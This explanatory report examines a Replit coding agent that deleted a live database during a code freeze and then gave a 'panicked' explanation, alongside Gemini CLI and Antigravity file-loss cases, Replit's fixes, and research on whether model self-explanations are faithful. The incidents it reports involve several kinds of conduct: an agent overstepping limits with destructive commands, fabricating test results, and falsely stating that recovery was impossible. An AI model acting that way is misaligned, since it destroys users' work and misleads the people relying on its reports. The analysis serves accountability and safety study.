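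Even a clear result would support only the first claim, because an agent following a fixed routine for empty tables would behave the same way. To show panic, researchers would need to find a pattern inside the model that corresponds to it, show that the pattern was active before the command, and suppress it to see whether the agent still ran the command. That requires access to the model's internals, which Anthropic has for the Claude models that The Stack names. No one has published either test for this session.

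The routine explanation is plausible. Prisma, a company that makes database software, writes that most data loss caused by agents comes from a handful of commands that change the structure of tables. When a database got into a state that older versions of Prisma's software couldn't handle, they suggested a command that wipes the database, and people, and later their agents, ran it. Prisma puts `prisma db push`, which updates a database to match the structure recorded in the project's code, in the same group.

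Prisma wasn't writing about Lemkin's project, and no published account identifies the database tool his project used. But the script the agent named in its reply to his complaint was `npm run db:push`. An agent that thought the empty results meant the tables were set up wrongly could have run this script as an ordinary repair, without panicking, though it would still have been a bad guess and a breach of the freeze.

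The agent didn't name the command in its later list of reasons. Kicevski (2025), in *AI Coding Tool Deleted Entire Live Database During Code Freeze*, gives the list as five steps, and in the fourth the agent ran a destructive command without asking. BGR's *AI 'Vibe Coding' Agent Deleted An Entire Database Because It Panicked* also quotes this step. Someone with only the list would know the supposed motive but not which command to look for in a log.

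### Were the tables already empty?

The agent blamed the command for the data loss, but by its own account the data already seemed to be gone. Gil writes in Gizmodo that the agent detected "what looked like an empty database", which suggests that the records were still there, though there are other possibilities.

| Why the results were empty | What the command would then have done | What would show it |
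|---|---|---|
| Something had already deleted the records | Replaced empty tables with empty tables | A deletion in the database's history before the command |
| The query went to the wrong place | Destroyed records that the query never reached | The connection details and text of the query |
| The query failed, and the code treated the error as "no results" | Destroyed records that were there all along | An error in the application's log |
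| The agent saw the empty results only after the command | Destroyed the records and caused the empty results | The times of the query and the command |

Some evidence supports an earlier deletion. Lemkin later found that Replit couldn't guarantee that a unit test would run without deleting a database, so a test could have emptied the tables. The agent may have run that test itself, in which case Masad's statement that the agent deleted the data would still be true. But if the deletion did happen earlier, any panic came after the loss and couldn't have caused it.

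A wrong connection is less likely. Production data did disappear, so if `db:push` caused the loss, it reached the production database. The agent's queries would have had to go to a different database, but SaaStr says the project had only one. The agent could still have queried the wrong table in it.

A failed query could have made a full table look empty if the app's code caught the error and returned an empty list. This explanation fits the agent's story best, because the records would still have been there for the command to destroy. It is also plausible in an app with this many bugs.

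The agent may also have reversed the order of events. In its first message to Lemkin, it wrote that the database appeared empty but did not mention running a command. It may have first seen the empty tables after the damage, when Lemkin came back, and then, when he objected, said it had seen them before running the command. A model could make that mistake when explaining events from a long transcript or a summary of one.

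No public log shows which of these possibilities is correct. Knowing when the query and the command ran, and when the records disappeared, would rule out most of them. Neon's history of changes to the data should have included the time the records disappeared.

### Where else the word could have come from

The agent wrote "panicked" only after Lemkin objected. Fortune says the admission came when he questioned the agent, and Tom's Hardware says it came "when pushed". Such pressure can change what a model says about its earlier choices.

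Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models choose the better of two AI responses and then challenged them in two ways. In one version, the experimenter told the model, without pressure, that it had preferred the response it had actually rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In the other version, the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but pressured the model. The thirteen models with clean data for this version gave way at a median rate of 91.4%.

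An opinion about two pieces of text is easier to give up than a fact about a command, and the agent was right to agree with Lemkin's complaint, which was largely true. Pressure is more likely to have affected the motive the agent gave, which nothing in the transcript could contradict.

Models tend to defend a bad decision when the request is less hostile. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) tested this with three models, which explained another system's actions rather than their own. Given 20 demonstrably wrong decisions, two of the models confidently justified 16 and the third justified 19. They presented the errors as caution about cost, for example, or as following a forecast. The samples are small, but they suggest that, if asked a neutral question, Replit's agent might have given a different account. It might have said,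 for example, that it was bringing the tables back into line with the code. Lemkin's published exchanges include no neutral question for comparison.

Training text is another likely source of the word. People who have broken something important at work often say that they panicked, and a model learns from a lot of this writing. In the Hacker News thread on frontpage, a commenter called hexaga similarly argued that the shame in Gemini CLI's apology came from the training data, which contains plenty of it.

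A model can even apologize for an error that someone else introduced and say what it had meant to write instead. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers secretly replaced every "the" in a model's answer with another word as the model was writing. In one trial, the researchers' replacement word, "Rowboat", appeared after a sentence about the days of the week. The model wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" and added "My mistake!"

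The agent could also have chosen the word based on the events in the transcript, whatever Lemkin's tone. If the transcript contained the freeze, the empty results and the forbidden command, any account linking them needed a reason for the agent to have broken the freeze. "Panicked" is the kind of reason a person would give. Two days earlier, the agent had called itself "lazy and deceptive" after making up test results, which is also how a person might explain doing that.

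Gemini CLI's "gross incompetence" is even less useful as an explanation than "I panicked." The phrase is a judgment of the agent's performance and doesn't help predict which command would go wrong or why. A model can also blame itself severely for a mistake it mostly didn't make. Part of Gemini CLI's confession was that it had misread the move commands as successful, but those commands had in fact moved the files.

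The two agents ran on models from different companies, so the resemblance between their apologies also suggests a shared source in human writing. Gemini CLI wrote that it had failed "completely and catastrophically", and Replit's agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". As far as the published accounts show, Gupta had asked Gemini CLI to find and reverse its changes, so it may have used this kind of language without being accused.

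### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested models' explanations by planting a cause for the model's behavior and checking whether the model mentions it. In early work summarized in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering.

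Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported a similar test of models trained to reason at length. The researchers added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young extended the test to twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hints. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for every model. The scoring is also uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

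Young found, using a keyword count, that the models acknowledged the hints in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases but in their final answers in only about 28.6%. If the same is true of coding agents, any reasoning Replit's agent wrote before running the command would be better evidence of why it deleted the data than the chat messages Lemkin posted.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) describes a more direct test, done at Anthropic. Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, while it dealt with a particular concept. He then added the recorded pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials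 without an injection, the production models never reported one.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. In some trials, he also added the concept of that word to the model's activations from before the answer. Opus 4 and 4.1 then said more often that they had meant the word, and made up a reason why it had come to mind.

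The models judged whether they had meant the word partly from their earlier internal states, but they invented the reasons they gave. "I ran the command because I panicked" could also draw partly on the agent's earlier internal states while giving an invented reason.

Later work has reproduced the detection result but also found limits to it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a replication in an open-weight coding model and a study in which extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found models that denied an injection in their written answers even though their internal signals registered it. It also discusses evidence that models can't reliably tell an injection from a matching change to the input text, so they may notice that something is odd without knowing what it is.

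The experiment closest to "I panicked" is in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026). Four models worked as agents on an impossible task in which a system rejected everything they submitted, each time with a new requirement. With every tool call, they had to describe their state and rate their distress from 1 to 7. One tool was described as relieving strain and returning the system to normal, but it did nothing.

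After the models used this tool, their distress ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the runs succeeded. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect. The soothing description produced the full drop even when the tool's reply was neutral. The ratings therefore didn't track how the task was going. They may have been inaccurate, or they may have accurately tracked an internal state that a few words could change. Szeider doesn't rule out the second possibility.

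### What applies to an agent questioned afterwards

The studies of hints show that a model's explanation can leave out the cause of its answer. They don't measure how often a model invents an emotion. The researchers also knew the cause because they had added the hints to the exam questions themselves. No one knows what caused the Replit command, so the percentages from these studies can't give the odds that "panicked" was wrong.

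Lindsey's study is more relevant to the case because he tested both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the models The Stack names. But his 20% figure is the detection rate for concepts he had artificially strengthened, at the settings that worked best. He warns that even when a model correctly detects such a concept, the emotional reactions it describes may be made up. His result is consistent with these models having some real self-knowledge, but it doesn't support a particular claim of panic.

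Timing also matters, because Szeider's models rated their state during the task, while Lemkin's agent described its state afterwards, with his complaint already in the context window. The agent's earlier reasoning may no longer have been in that window. When Wu removed the reasons for a choice and kept only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false account of its choice 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Six of the fifteen models still caught almost every false account.

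An agent's session also involves many more steps than answering an exam question. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that an explanation of an agent's behavior has to account for its sequence of actions and tool calls. "I panicked" explains at most one of those steps. It doesn't explain why the query came back empty or why nothing in the system stopped the command.

### Is it worth asking an agent why?

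The best argument for asking an agent to explain itself comes from the programmer gpm, who said that an agent can quickly reread a transcript that the user may not fully see. The commenter ilikepi objected that the model had already made its mistake with the same text available. gpm replied that choosing an action and explaining it afterwards are different tasks, so a model can fail at the first and succeed at the second. As an example, gpm posted part of a session in which Claude deleted a file by mistake, noticed without being told, and restored it.

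Another commenter, dkersten, said Claude had deleted the files in a database folder while redoing a task that was already checked off. When dkersten asked why, Claude replied that it had thought the task was still to be done and had deleted the files because the folder wasn't empty. This answer is useful because a user can check the task list and the folder's contents.

The commenter nullc proposed showing a model an invented history and asking it to explain "its" actions, and expected any answer to sound plausible but have no connection to what really happened. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Models almost never objected when one of their earlier turns was replaced with text from another source and they were simply asked to continue. Some models were also more likely to claim records of coding work as their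 own when the work had succeeded.

But nullc's trick wouldn't work on every model. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 95% of the altered reasoning passages when Wang and colleagues asked it directly, using the strongest prompting they tested. Much of this ability seems to depend on surface clues, such as writing style and stray formatting tags, so a model that recognizes its own style could still be wrong about why it ran a command.

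Neither side of the argument rules out useful explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behavior, which is a better test than whether they sound sincere. It would have been useful to ask the Replit agent for the exact query that returned nothing, its full output, and the commands run before and after it. The agent could still have misreported these, but Replit could have checked its answers against the logs.

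### Did the agent lie or confess?

Lemkin accused the agent of lying about the deletion. According to Audience Intelligence's *Twelve days into the experiment*, he said on a podcast, "It lied on purpose." But Fortune reports that he thought the agent had either made up its claim about the rollback or hadn't known that one was possible, in which case it wouldn't have been lying.

In the Hacker News thread, johnisgood argued that lying requires an intent to deceive, which in turn requires goals, mental states and consciousness, and that language models lack these. On this view, a model has intent only in the sense that a thermostat "tries" to keep a room warm. Another commenter, recursive, replied that models can have objectives, that false statements can advance them, and that many people already call this lying. Recursive added that companies build these systems in secret and have commercial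 reasons to shape what they say, and so saw no reason to give them the benefit of the doubt.

Under johnisgood's definition, a model can lie only if it is conscious. Logs can't settle that, so no evidence about a particular session could show that a model lied. The broader use of "lie" is more practical, since users need a word for false statements that make a system's work look better than it is. But using the word for every false statement would not distinguish an agent that never saw an error message from one that saw it and reported success anyway.

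A reasonable compromise is to use the word when the agent had the truth in its context window and the false statement served an objective it had been pursuing. By that standard, the strongest evidence against Replit's agent is the test results it made up before the deletion. The agent itself had written the fixed values into the code, and they made unfinished work look finished.

The agent's message that something must have cleared the data is harder to judge. If the record of `db:push` was still in its context window, the message was at least seriously misleading. But Lemkin had returned after a break, and the program may have given the agent only a summary of the earlier work. The agent's claim about the rollback looks more like ignorance if SaaStr is right that it couldn't read Replit's internal documentation.

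"I panicked" is best described as confabulation, because the agent probably had nothing in its context window that could confirm or contradict it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that patients who confabulate believe what they say. Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, but the term fits the agent's statement either way.

"Confess" has a similar problem. A person's confession is credible partly because the person remembers the event and usually has something to lose by admitting to it. The agent had only the text in its context window and had nothing to lose by admitting fault. People are also poor judges of their own motives. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but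 none mentioned position as a reason. A human engineer who said "I panicked" could therefore also be wrong about the cause, though the engineer would at least remember the moment.

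## How did the agents' statements affect recovery?

Lemkin got his data back within about a day of the agent telling him it was impossible. Gupta still described his files as lost when he published his page four days after the incident. Both men later said they had trusted an AI's account too much, although neither case shows exactly what they would have done without it.

### What Replit's rollback covered

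According to Soto, Replit's older rollback feature restored code, but restoring code alone won't bring back a working app if someone has deleted the data. App History, which Replit launched in May 2025, added the state of the database to each checkpoint.

App History also let users preview a checkpoint before returning to it. The preview ran the old version of the app on a separate branch of the database, so using it did not affect the live app. Lemkin could therefore have tested the agent's claim at almost no risk by opening a preview from before the deletion and checking whether the executives' records were there.

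Replit announced the rollback feature in its May 16 release notes as "time travel" through a project's history. The notes mentioned recovering from "missteps" but did not mention databases. The quick-start guide that The Stack quoted did mention database changes, and added that a rollback affected "your entire development environment".

Lemkin's project had only one database, so a development rollback also restored the live data, though a careful reader might have taken "development" to mean that live data was excluded. Using one database for both had exposed his contacts to the agent's tests, but it also made them easy to recover.

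### Why the agent said it was impossible

After the rollback worked, Lemkin asked in an X post quoted by 80 Level why the agent did not know how the feature worked. Masad replied that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to LatestLY. He didn't say why it lacked them, or whether it could have looked up the public guide instead.

Missing documentation explains why the agent didn't know the answer, but not why it confidently said "no". It may have repeated outdated information. Before App History, Replit's rollback could fairly be described as restoring only code. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models The Stack names, in the same month as that feature, so their training text probably contained little or nothing about it.

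The agent may also have reasoned from the command it had run. According to PC Gamer, the reason it gave was that the command had replaced the tables with empty ones. That would affect only the current database, not the history that Neon kept separately. The agent also claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database, which would have required erasing that history, but it never named a command that could have done so in its published messages.

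### How long Lemkin believed it

Lemkin repeated the claim in public. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as writing "No ability to rollback" and saying that he would never trust Replit again.

He posted about the deletion at 9:48 p.m. California time on July 17, and LatestLY dates his post about the successful rollback to July 18. The posts were at most about 19 hours apart if that date is in UTC, or about 26 hours if it is in California time. He may have tried the rollback some time before he posted about it.

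SaaStr later wrote that the agent's misinformation "nearly convinced us" that the data was permanently lost. Lemkin's posts from the time suggest it did convince him, at least for a few hours. His remark to Fortune that he would have challenged the agent is weaker evidence of whether he believed the data was lost, because he was talking about the agent's statement that it had deleted the database.

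It is unclear why Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. Replit may have suggested it. Masad said he contacted Lemkin on Friday morning to offer help, and July 18 was a Friday, so they could have spoken before the rollback. A suggestion from Replit would also explain why the article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. But Lemkin might equally have taken advice from someone on X, or seen the option in Replit and clicked on it.

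### Was the recovery manual?

Fortune says Lemkin recovered the data "manually", while Masad described a "one-click restore". Both probably refer to the same process. In Replit's current instructions, the user picks a checkpoint, selects "Rollback to here" and confirms. This is manual in that a person does it instead of the agent.

Lemkin credits the rollback in his post, which supports this reading. None of the accounts describes him re-entering contacts or rebuilding the database from a spreadsheet. Soto had described one-click restore two months before PC Gamer wrote that it was "now in place", a phrase that makes it sound like a response to the incident.

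### Should he have read the manual?

The Stack wrote that Lemkin's "blithe acceptance" of the agent's answer might show that he hadn't read the manual. The criticism is fair because the guide was public, and a short passage in it contradicted the agent's claim that rollbacks didn't cover databases.

The guide would have given Lemkin a good reason to try a rollback, though it couldn't have settled whether one would work, because the agent had also said that a rollback was impossible "in this case".

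Critics also expect a lot of Replit's users. The product is for people who describe what they want to an agent, and many will naturally ask the same agent for help when something breaks. A company that offers this kind of service is partly responsible when its agent gives wrong answers about the product.

SaaStr's statement that the false claim "nearly prevented data recovery" is harder to support. The claim delayed recovery by about a day at most, and Replit had backups and was in touch with Lemkin from Friday morning. Even if he had never tried the rollback, Replit would probably have told him about it.

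But Neon typically kept up to seven days of history, so the state of the database just before the deletion might have become unavailable around July 24. If Lemkin had believed the agent and waited a week, the data could have become unrecoverable, as the agent had falsely claimed it already was.

That risk is greater for someone whose complaint doesn't reach the chief executive. In *Ability to roll back to a Deployed version*, an undated thread on Replit's forum, a user reported losing weeks of work when the agent erased a database and "said its unrecoverable". Other users recommended regular data exports and Git, a system for tracking versions of code. Nobody suggested restoring the database from a checkpoint. The report is unverified and may predate App History, in which case the agent could have been right.

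### When is a restore worth trying?

Lemkin didn't need to know whether the agent was right before trying the rollback. Suppose, as a made-up example, that replacing lost data would take 100 hours and trying to restore it would take 1 hour.

If *p* is the probability that the restore works, the attempt takes 1 hour and saves an average of 100*p* hours, so it is worth making when *p* is above 1%. The user should give up without trying only if they are more than 99% certain that a restore is impossible. An agent's word doesn't justify that much certainty, especially if the agent can't read the product's documentation.

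A rollback discards work done since the checkpoint, which changes the calculation. Suppose it would wipe out 5 hours of later work, whether or not it recovered the data. The user would then lose 6 hours by trying it, and *p* would have to be above 6% to justify the attempt. If the user first spent half an hour copying the current state of the project, they would lose only 1.5 hours, and the threshold would fall to 1.5%. Copying first is therefore worthwhile, even for someone who expects the rollback to work.

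Lemkin risked losing recent work, including the core pages rewritten on the day of the deletion. It is not known which checkpoint he chose or whether the new versions survived.

The chat is also worth copying before a rollback. Replit's rollback returned the agent's context to its state at the checkpoint, so the agent would have lost its record of the deletion and of its false claim. Lemkin had already posted screenshots, but a user without copies could recover their data and lose much of the evidence of what went wrong.

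Choosing the right checkpoint can also be difficult. The agent said the database looked empty before it ran the command. In the longer version of its admission that 80 Level quotes, it said it had thought the command was safe because "Drizzle said 'No changes detected.'" Drizzle is a tool for managing a database's structure.

If the agent was right about all of this, the records could have disappeared before the command, and a checkpoint from just before it might also contain empty tables. The user could then preview progressively older checkpoints until the records appeared. A user who tried only the latest checkpoint could wrongly conclude that the agent had been right and the data was gone.

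Rollbacks can also fail. In *Agent broke my project*, another unverified post on Replit's forum, a user wrote that a rollback was reported as complete but left the agent's unfinished work in place. Replit now tells users to check the files, the database and the agent's context after a rollback. It also says they can roll forward again if they haven't made new changes since. Replit's *Data Recovery* page warns that restoring a database changes live data, which is another reason to make a copy first.

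### What Gupta could have tried

In its last message, Gemini CLI told Gupta that his files were in an unknown location and that the loss was irreversible. The first claim was true and, on its own, would have given him a reason to search the rest of the computer. But the second implied that searching was pointless.

Several recovery tools existed in July 2025, though most of them were meant for a different kind of loss.

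| Tool | What it could have done for Gupta | Did he report trying it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent to reverse the moves | Put the files back, if the agent used the right path | Yes, and it failed |
| Searching for the files | Found them, if the search covered the whole C: drive | Yes, but the reported searches failed |
| Gemini CLI checkpoints | Restored copies to the project folder, if a checkpoint existed | Not in the published accounts |
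| Windows File History | Restored earlier copies, if he had already turned it on | Not in the published accounts |
| Undelete software | Nothing useful, because the files still existed | Not in the published accounts |

Gemini CLI's checkpoint feature was off by default. When on, it saved a checkpoint before the agent used a file-editing tool, such as the one that writes a file. Moving files with a shell command probably didn't trigger a checkpoint, so there may have been nothing to restore even if Gupta had turned the feature on.

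File History is a backup feature built into Windows that saves copies of personal files to another drive. It would have been the most useful tool if Gupta's explanation had been right, because it can restore overwritten files. Undelete software, such as Microsoft's free Windows File Recovery, searches a disk for the remains of deleted files.

The simplest approach would have been to search the whole drive by name. For a file called `a.txt`, the command `dir C:\a.txt /s` lists every copy on the C: drive and the folder each one is in. The search takes a few minutes and, unlike a rollback, doesn't discard anything.

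There is mixed evidence that the agent's statement changed Gupta's decisions. The failed searches in Slashdot's summary and the failed reversal that WinBuzzer reports both came before the agent's final admission, so the word "irreversible" can't be why those searches missed the files and could only have affected what he did afterwards.

The best evidence that the agent's statements affected recovery is Gupta's later comment on his bug report, in which he regretted not searching more thoroughly. But he blamed both the agent's responses and the AI-assisted analysis. The analysis may have done more harm, because it said the files had been overwritten, which would have left nothing to search for.

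He might also have stopped looking without either of them. He had set up the folder to test coding agents, and the published accounts don't show how much its contents mattered to him. It is also unclear what finally led him to look in the top-level folder of the C: drive.

### Later reports about Antigravity

An agent's message after a loss can also help the user. Two unverified user reports on Google's developer forum about Antigravity, a later Google coding tool, describe very different messages.

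The earlier one is Saw_Moe's *Claude deleted my one week work!*, which is undated but appeared by March 2026. The user quoted the agent as admitting that it had accidentally deleted a web app's whole folder and that a command running for more than 16 minutes "went rogue". The quoted message lists what was lost but includes nothing about how to recover it.

The recovery advice came from other people in the thread. One gave instructions for Local History, a code editor feature that keeps earlier versions of files, and said they had once written a script to recover their own files from it. Saw_Moe didn't report whether the instructions worked.

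In the other thread, *CRITICAL BUG*, a user reported that Antigravity erased the C: drive of a Windows laptop on July 21, 2026, after the user asked it to delete some working folders. According to the agent's message, it ran `rmdir /s /q \`, in which the lone backslash stands for the root of the drive.

The agent apologized at least as much as Gemini CLI had and called the damage "irreparable". But it told the user to turn the computer off immediately, because Windows could write new data over the deleted files. It suggested checking OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, from another device and, if there was no copy there, running recovery software from a USB drive or consulting a specialist.

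This was mostly good advice. The weakest part was the agent's assurance that the files were still physically on the disk. That is often true of magnetic hard disks, but many laptops have solid-state drives, which can clear data soon after it is deleted. The user didn't say which kind the laptop had.

In their first post, the user described the loss as "total and irreversible" and said it included decades of files with no cloud copy. In a later post, the user said they had recovered most of the files, the vast majority of which had been synced to the cloud. The user also changed their account of permissions, saying at first that the agent ran commands without asking and later that it asked so often that approving became a habit.

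The recovery matches the agent's suggestion to look in the cloud, but the user credited their own "established digital workflows" and didn't mention the advice. The agent gave usable recovery steps in the same message as an exaggerated apology, but the report doesn't show that those steps made a difference.

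## How did Replit and Google respond?

Amjad Masad answered Lemkin on X on July 20, 2025, three days after the deletion. He wrote that Replit's agent had deleted production data while working in development and that this "should never be possible". He then listed what Replit had done or planned to do. NDTV and *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, from California Insider, reproduce parts of the post, including the promise of a refund and a post-incident review.

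| Item in the post | Failure it addresses | Did Replit need the agent's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | The agent could reach live data while building the app | No |
| Staging environments (copies of the live app for final tests) | Lemkin had no safe place to try changes before they went live | No |
| One-click restore | The data was gone | No, though it contradicts the agent's claim that a rollback was impossible |
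| Internal documentation for the agent | The agent gave a wrong answer about rollback | Yes, because the wrong answer was the failure |
| A planning or chat-only mode | The agent made changes during a freeze | No |
| A refund | The trouble the deletion caused Lemkin | No |
| A post-incident review | It was unclear exactly what had happened | Only as a claim to check against the logs |

Only the documentation fix was meant to correct a false statement by the agent. None of the fixes on the list addresses panic, or the fake test results and invented people that Lemkin had complained about before the deletion.

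Masad said the review would determine "exactly what happened", so Replit apparently chose its main fixes before it had finished investigating. That was reasonable for the most important fix, separate databases, because they protect live data whether the agent panicked, attempted a routine repair or ran a badly written test.

### How the databases work now

A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express that the main change was separating the databases (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025). The spokesperson said developers could already separate them, but had to set this up by hand. Lemkin could therefore have had two databases in July if he had known to ask for the second.

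Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the beta version of a feature that gave new apps a separate development database by default. Masad wrote that the rollout began over the weekend, while Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, says the feature arrived on the Monday.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but not the production one. For most apps, it can view production data through a read replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. Changes can take a moment to reach the copy, so an agent could wrongly report that a record added seconds ago is missing. The user can check by opening the production database in Replit's Database tool, which also starts in read-only mode.

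Replit connects the agent's sessions to the development database. If Lemkin's app were published on Replit today and the agent ran `npm run db:push` while working on it, the command would normally act on that database and leave the live contacts unchanged.

The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it deleted a column of phone numbers from the development database, the next time the user published the app, the column would be deleted from production too. Replit would first flag the possible data loss, offer a test on a copy of production, and wait for the user's approval. But a user who doesn't read code may well ask the agent whether to approve the change, and would then be relying on its account again.

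The protection also starts only when the user publishes the app, because that is when Replit creates the production database. If someone loads real contacts into an app they are still building, the contacts are stored in the development database, where the agent can change or delete them. SaaStr wrote that separation would have prevented its loss entirely, but this depends on whether Lemkin had published his app. The spokesperson said Lemkin had managed to "build and ship an entire app in just 10 days", while heise reported that Lemkin called the app a demo.

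The spokesperson also told The Cyber Express that the agent "cannot modify production data under any circumstance". This seems to cover only databases that Replit provides, since the spokesperson told developers in the same statement to control access to any outside systems they connect. An app can use an outside database if the user stores its connection details in Replit.

Replit did not shut down the databases shared by some older apps until June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Masad's post. When a user copied an app under the old system, the copy kept the original's database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same database.

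If live records disappear, the user can still run a point-in-time restore. This doesn't work if someone has removed the entire database, but Replit's support staff can recover it within seven days. After that, Replit deletes it permanently.

Replit had offered one-click restore since May, before the deletion, although SaaStr lists it among the changes Replit made afterward. The Stack quoted Masad as saying, "Thankfully, we have backups".

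### Did Replit blame "hallucination"?

Masad said the agent made the false rollback claim because it lacked the right internal documentation. TechTarget reported that Replit was rolling out a fix. SaaStr describes the agent's new access to the documentation as mandatory and says the agent could now suggest a rollback without being asked.

SaaStr wrote only that the agent would "presumably" describe recovery options accurately. Access to the right text makes a correct answer more likely, but agents sometimes contradict text in their own context window. A useful test would be to ask the agent in many new projects whether a rollback can restore the database, and compare its answers with the documentation. Neither Replit nor SaaStr seems to have published one.

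SFist gives a different explanation, reporting that Replit attributed the agent's rollback claim to "hallucination". It names no source for this, and Replit doesn't say so in any of its statements quoted elsewhere. In the closest one, the spokesperson told The Cyber Express that hallucinations in general are "an ongoing battle" that involves better prompts and giving models reliable context, but the quoted reply doesn't mention the rollback claim.

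The two explanations are compatible, but Masad's is more useful, since it identifies something Replit could fix.

The spokesperson said the key protection was to keep the agent inside a development environment. This limits the damage, but the agent can still invent test results and tell the user that the app works.

### Does a planning mode enforce a freeze?

Masad presented the planning mode as a response to what he called the "code freeze" pain. Tom's Hardware took this to mean a freeze "should also actually stick" in the future.

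SaaStr disagreed, writing that the mode would have let it keep asking the agent questions during the freeze but "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". It considered enforcing them an unsolved problem on every vibe coding platform.

Replit announced plan mode in its release notes of September 5, 2025, about seven weeks after Masad's post. In plan mode, a user can draw up a to-do list with the agent, then switch to build mode to carry it out. Replit's *Plan Mode* says that planning in this mode leaves the app's code and data unchanged. If the program actually blocks changes in plan mode, a user can freeze the code and data by staying in it.

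SaaStr's objection applies once the user wants anything changed. If Lemkin had frozen his app but wanted the agent to correct one spelling mistake, he would have had to switch to build mode. He could again have told the agent to leave everything else alone, but nothing would have enforced that instruction.

Another Replit help page, undated, describes planning "without a separate mode". Users ask for a plan in ordinary language, and the page advises them to say so explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out. If this is how Replit works now, the protection again depends on the agent following an instruction.

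Replit may have been working on a planning mode before the deletion. Anthropic had added one to Claude Code in June 2025, according to Tessl, and other companies were doing the same.

### The promised review

Replit does not appear to have published the review that Masad promised. The company may have finished one and kept it private, or shared it only with Lemkin.

The nearest substitute is an undated, 589-word post on Replit's blog. This account of it relies on a summary, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, from Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs. The post cites Lemkin's case as an example of what the new features should prevent. It describes the chat-only mode as still planned, so Replit probably published it before September 5. The summary covers the features but doesn't mention a timeline, command or cause.

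Masad also gave his side to the press. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes the opening of an exclusive article headlined as his account of "what really happened". According to that opening, the deletion "was not a catastrophic software failure", which is a milder verdict than the agent's own. The opening doesn't specify which command removed the records or whether the tables were already empty when the agent ran it.

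A full review could have answered both questions, but there isn't one. Masad's post confirms that the agent deleted the data but does not verify most of the agent's explanation.

### SaaStr's own review

The most detailed published analysis comes from the customer, SaaStr, which lists five problems: the shared database, the broken code freeze, the agent's false statements, its lack of documentation and the absence of a planning mode. SaaStr credits Replit with addressing most of them within 72 hours.

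SaaStr names the shared database as the biggest problem, but its description of the cause relies on the agent's own account. It says the agent "panicked" after seeing empty query results and ran destructive commands. The quotation marks suggest some doubt about the word, but the review treats the order of events as fact and cites no log showing that the empty results came first.

Later in the same review, SaaStr advises companies to independently verify critical information from AI agents, especially about data recovery and what a system can do. This is good advice, which SaaStr had learned from the false rollback claim. It applies equally to the agent's account of the cause, but SaaStr repeats that account with no sign of having checked it.

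The mistake does little harm to the review's recommendations, because none of them depends on whether the agent panicked. SaaStr advises keeping agents out of production unless a person explicitly authorizes access, testing backups without relying on the agent, and logging every action. The log would help test whether the agent panicked, although SaaStr expects too much when it says that audit trails should show "exactly what the AI did and why".

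Lemkin first replied to Masad with "Mega improvements - love it!", and he told Fortune that the changes were "good, important steps on a journey". But on July 22, in a post reproduced by SFist, he wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted" and that users must understand exactly what data an agent can access. Restricting that access works even if the agent's statements about itself are false.

### What Google did

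Google's response is much harder to trace than Replit's. The main published accounts of Gupta's case don't quote any reply from Google on issue 4586 or any press statement about the lost files. Google may still have replied on the issue page, contacted Gupta privately or fixed the bug without announcing it.

One source, the OECD AI incident monitor's entry *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), reports that the problems prompted Google to issue "urgent patches". But the monitor labels the entry's summary as AI-generated, and the summary combines the file loss with a separate security flaw that allowed silent data theft. The patches could have been for the security flaw alone, so the entry is poor evidence that Google fixed the problem behind Gupta's file loss.

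Gemini CLI has features that could help in a similar case, including sandboxes, checkpoints and a list of forbidden commands. No available source links any change in them to Gupta's report. They also might not solve his problem. If the program misread the destination path, for example, the fix would have to be in the code that passes paths to Windows.

Replit ran Lemkin's database on its own service, so it could examine the deletion and offer a backup. Google could neither inspect nor restore Gupta's files because they were on his own computer. Once he had found them, Google faced much less pressure to explain the incident publicly. Lemkin's data was also recovered, but Replit still had to explain why an agent building an app could delete live records.

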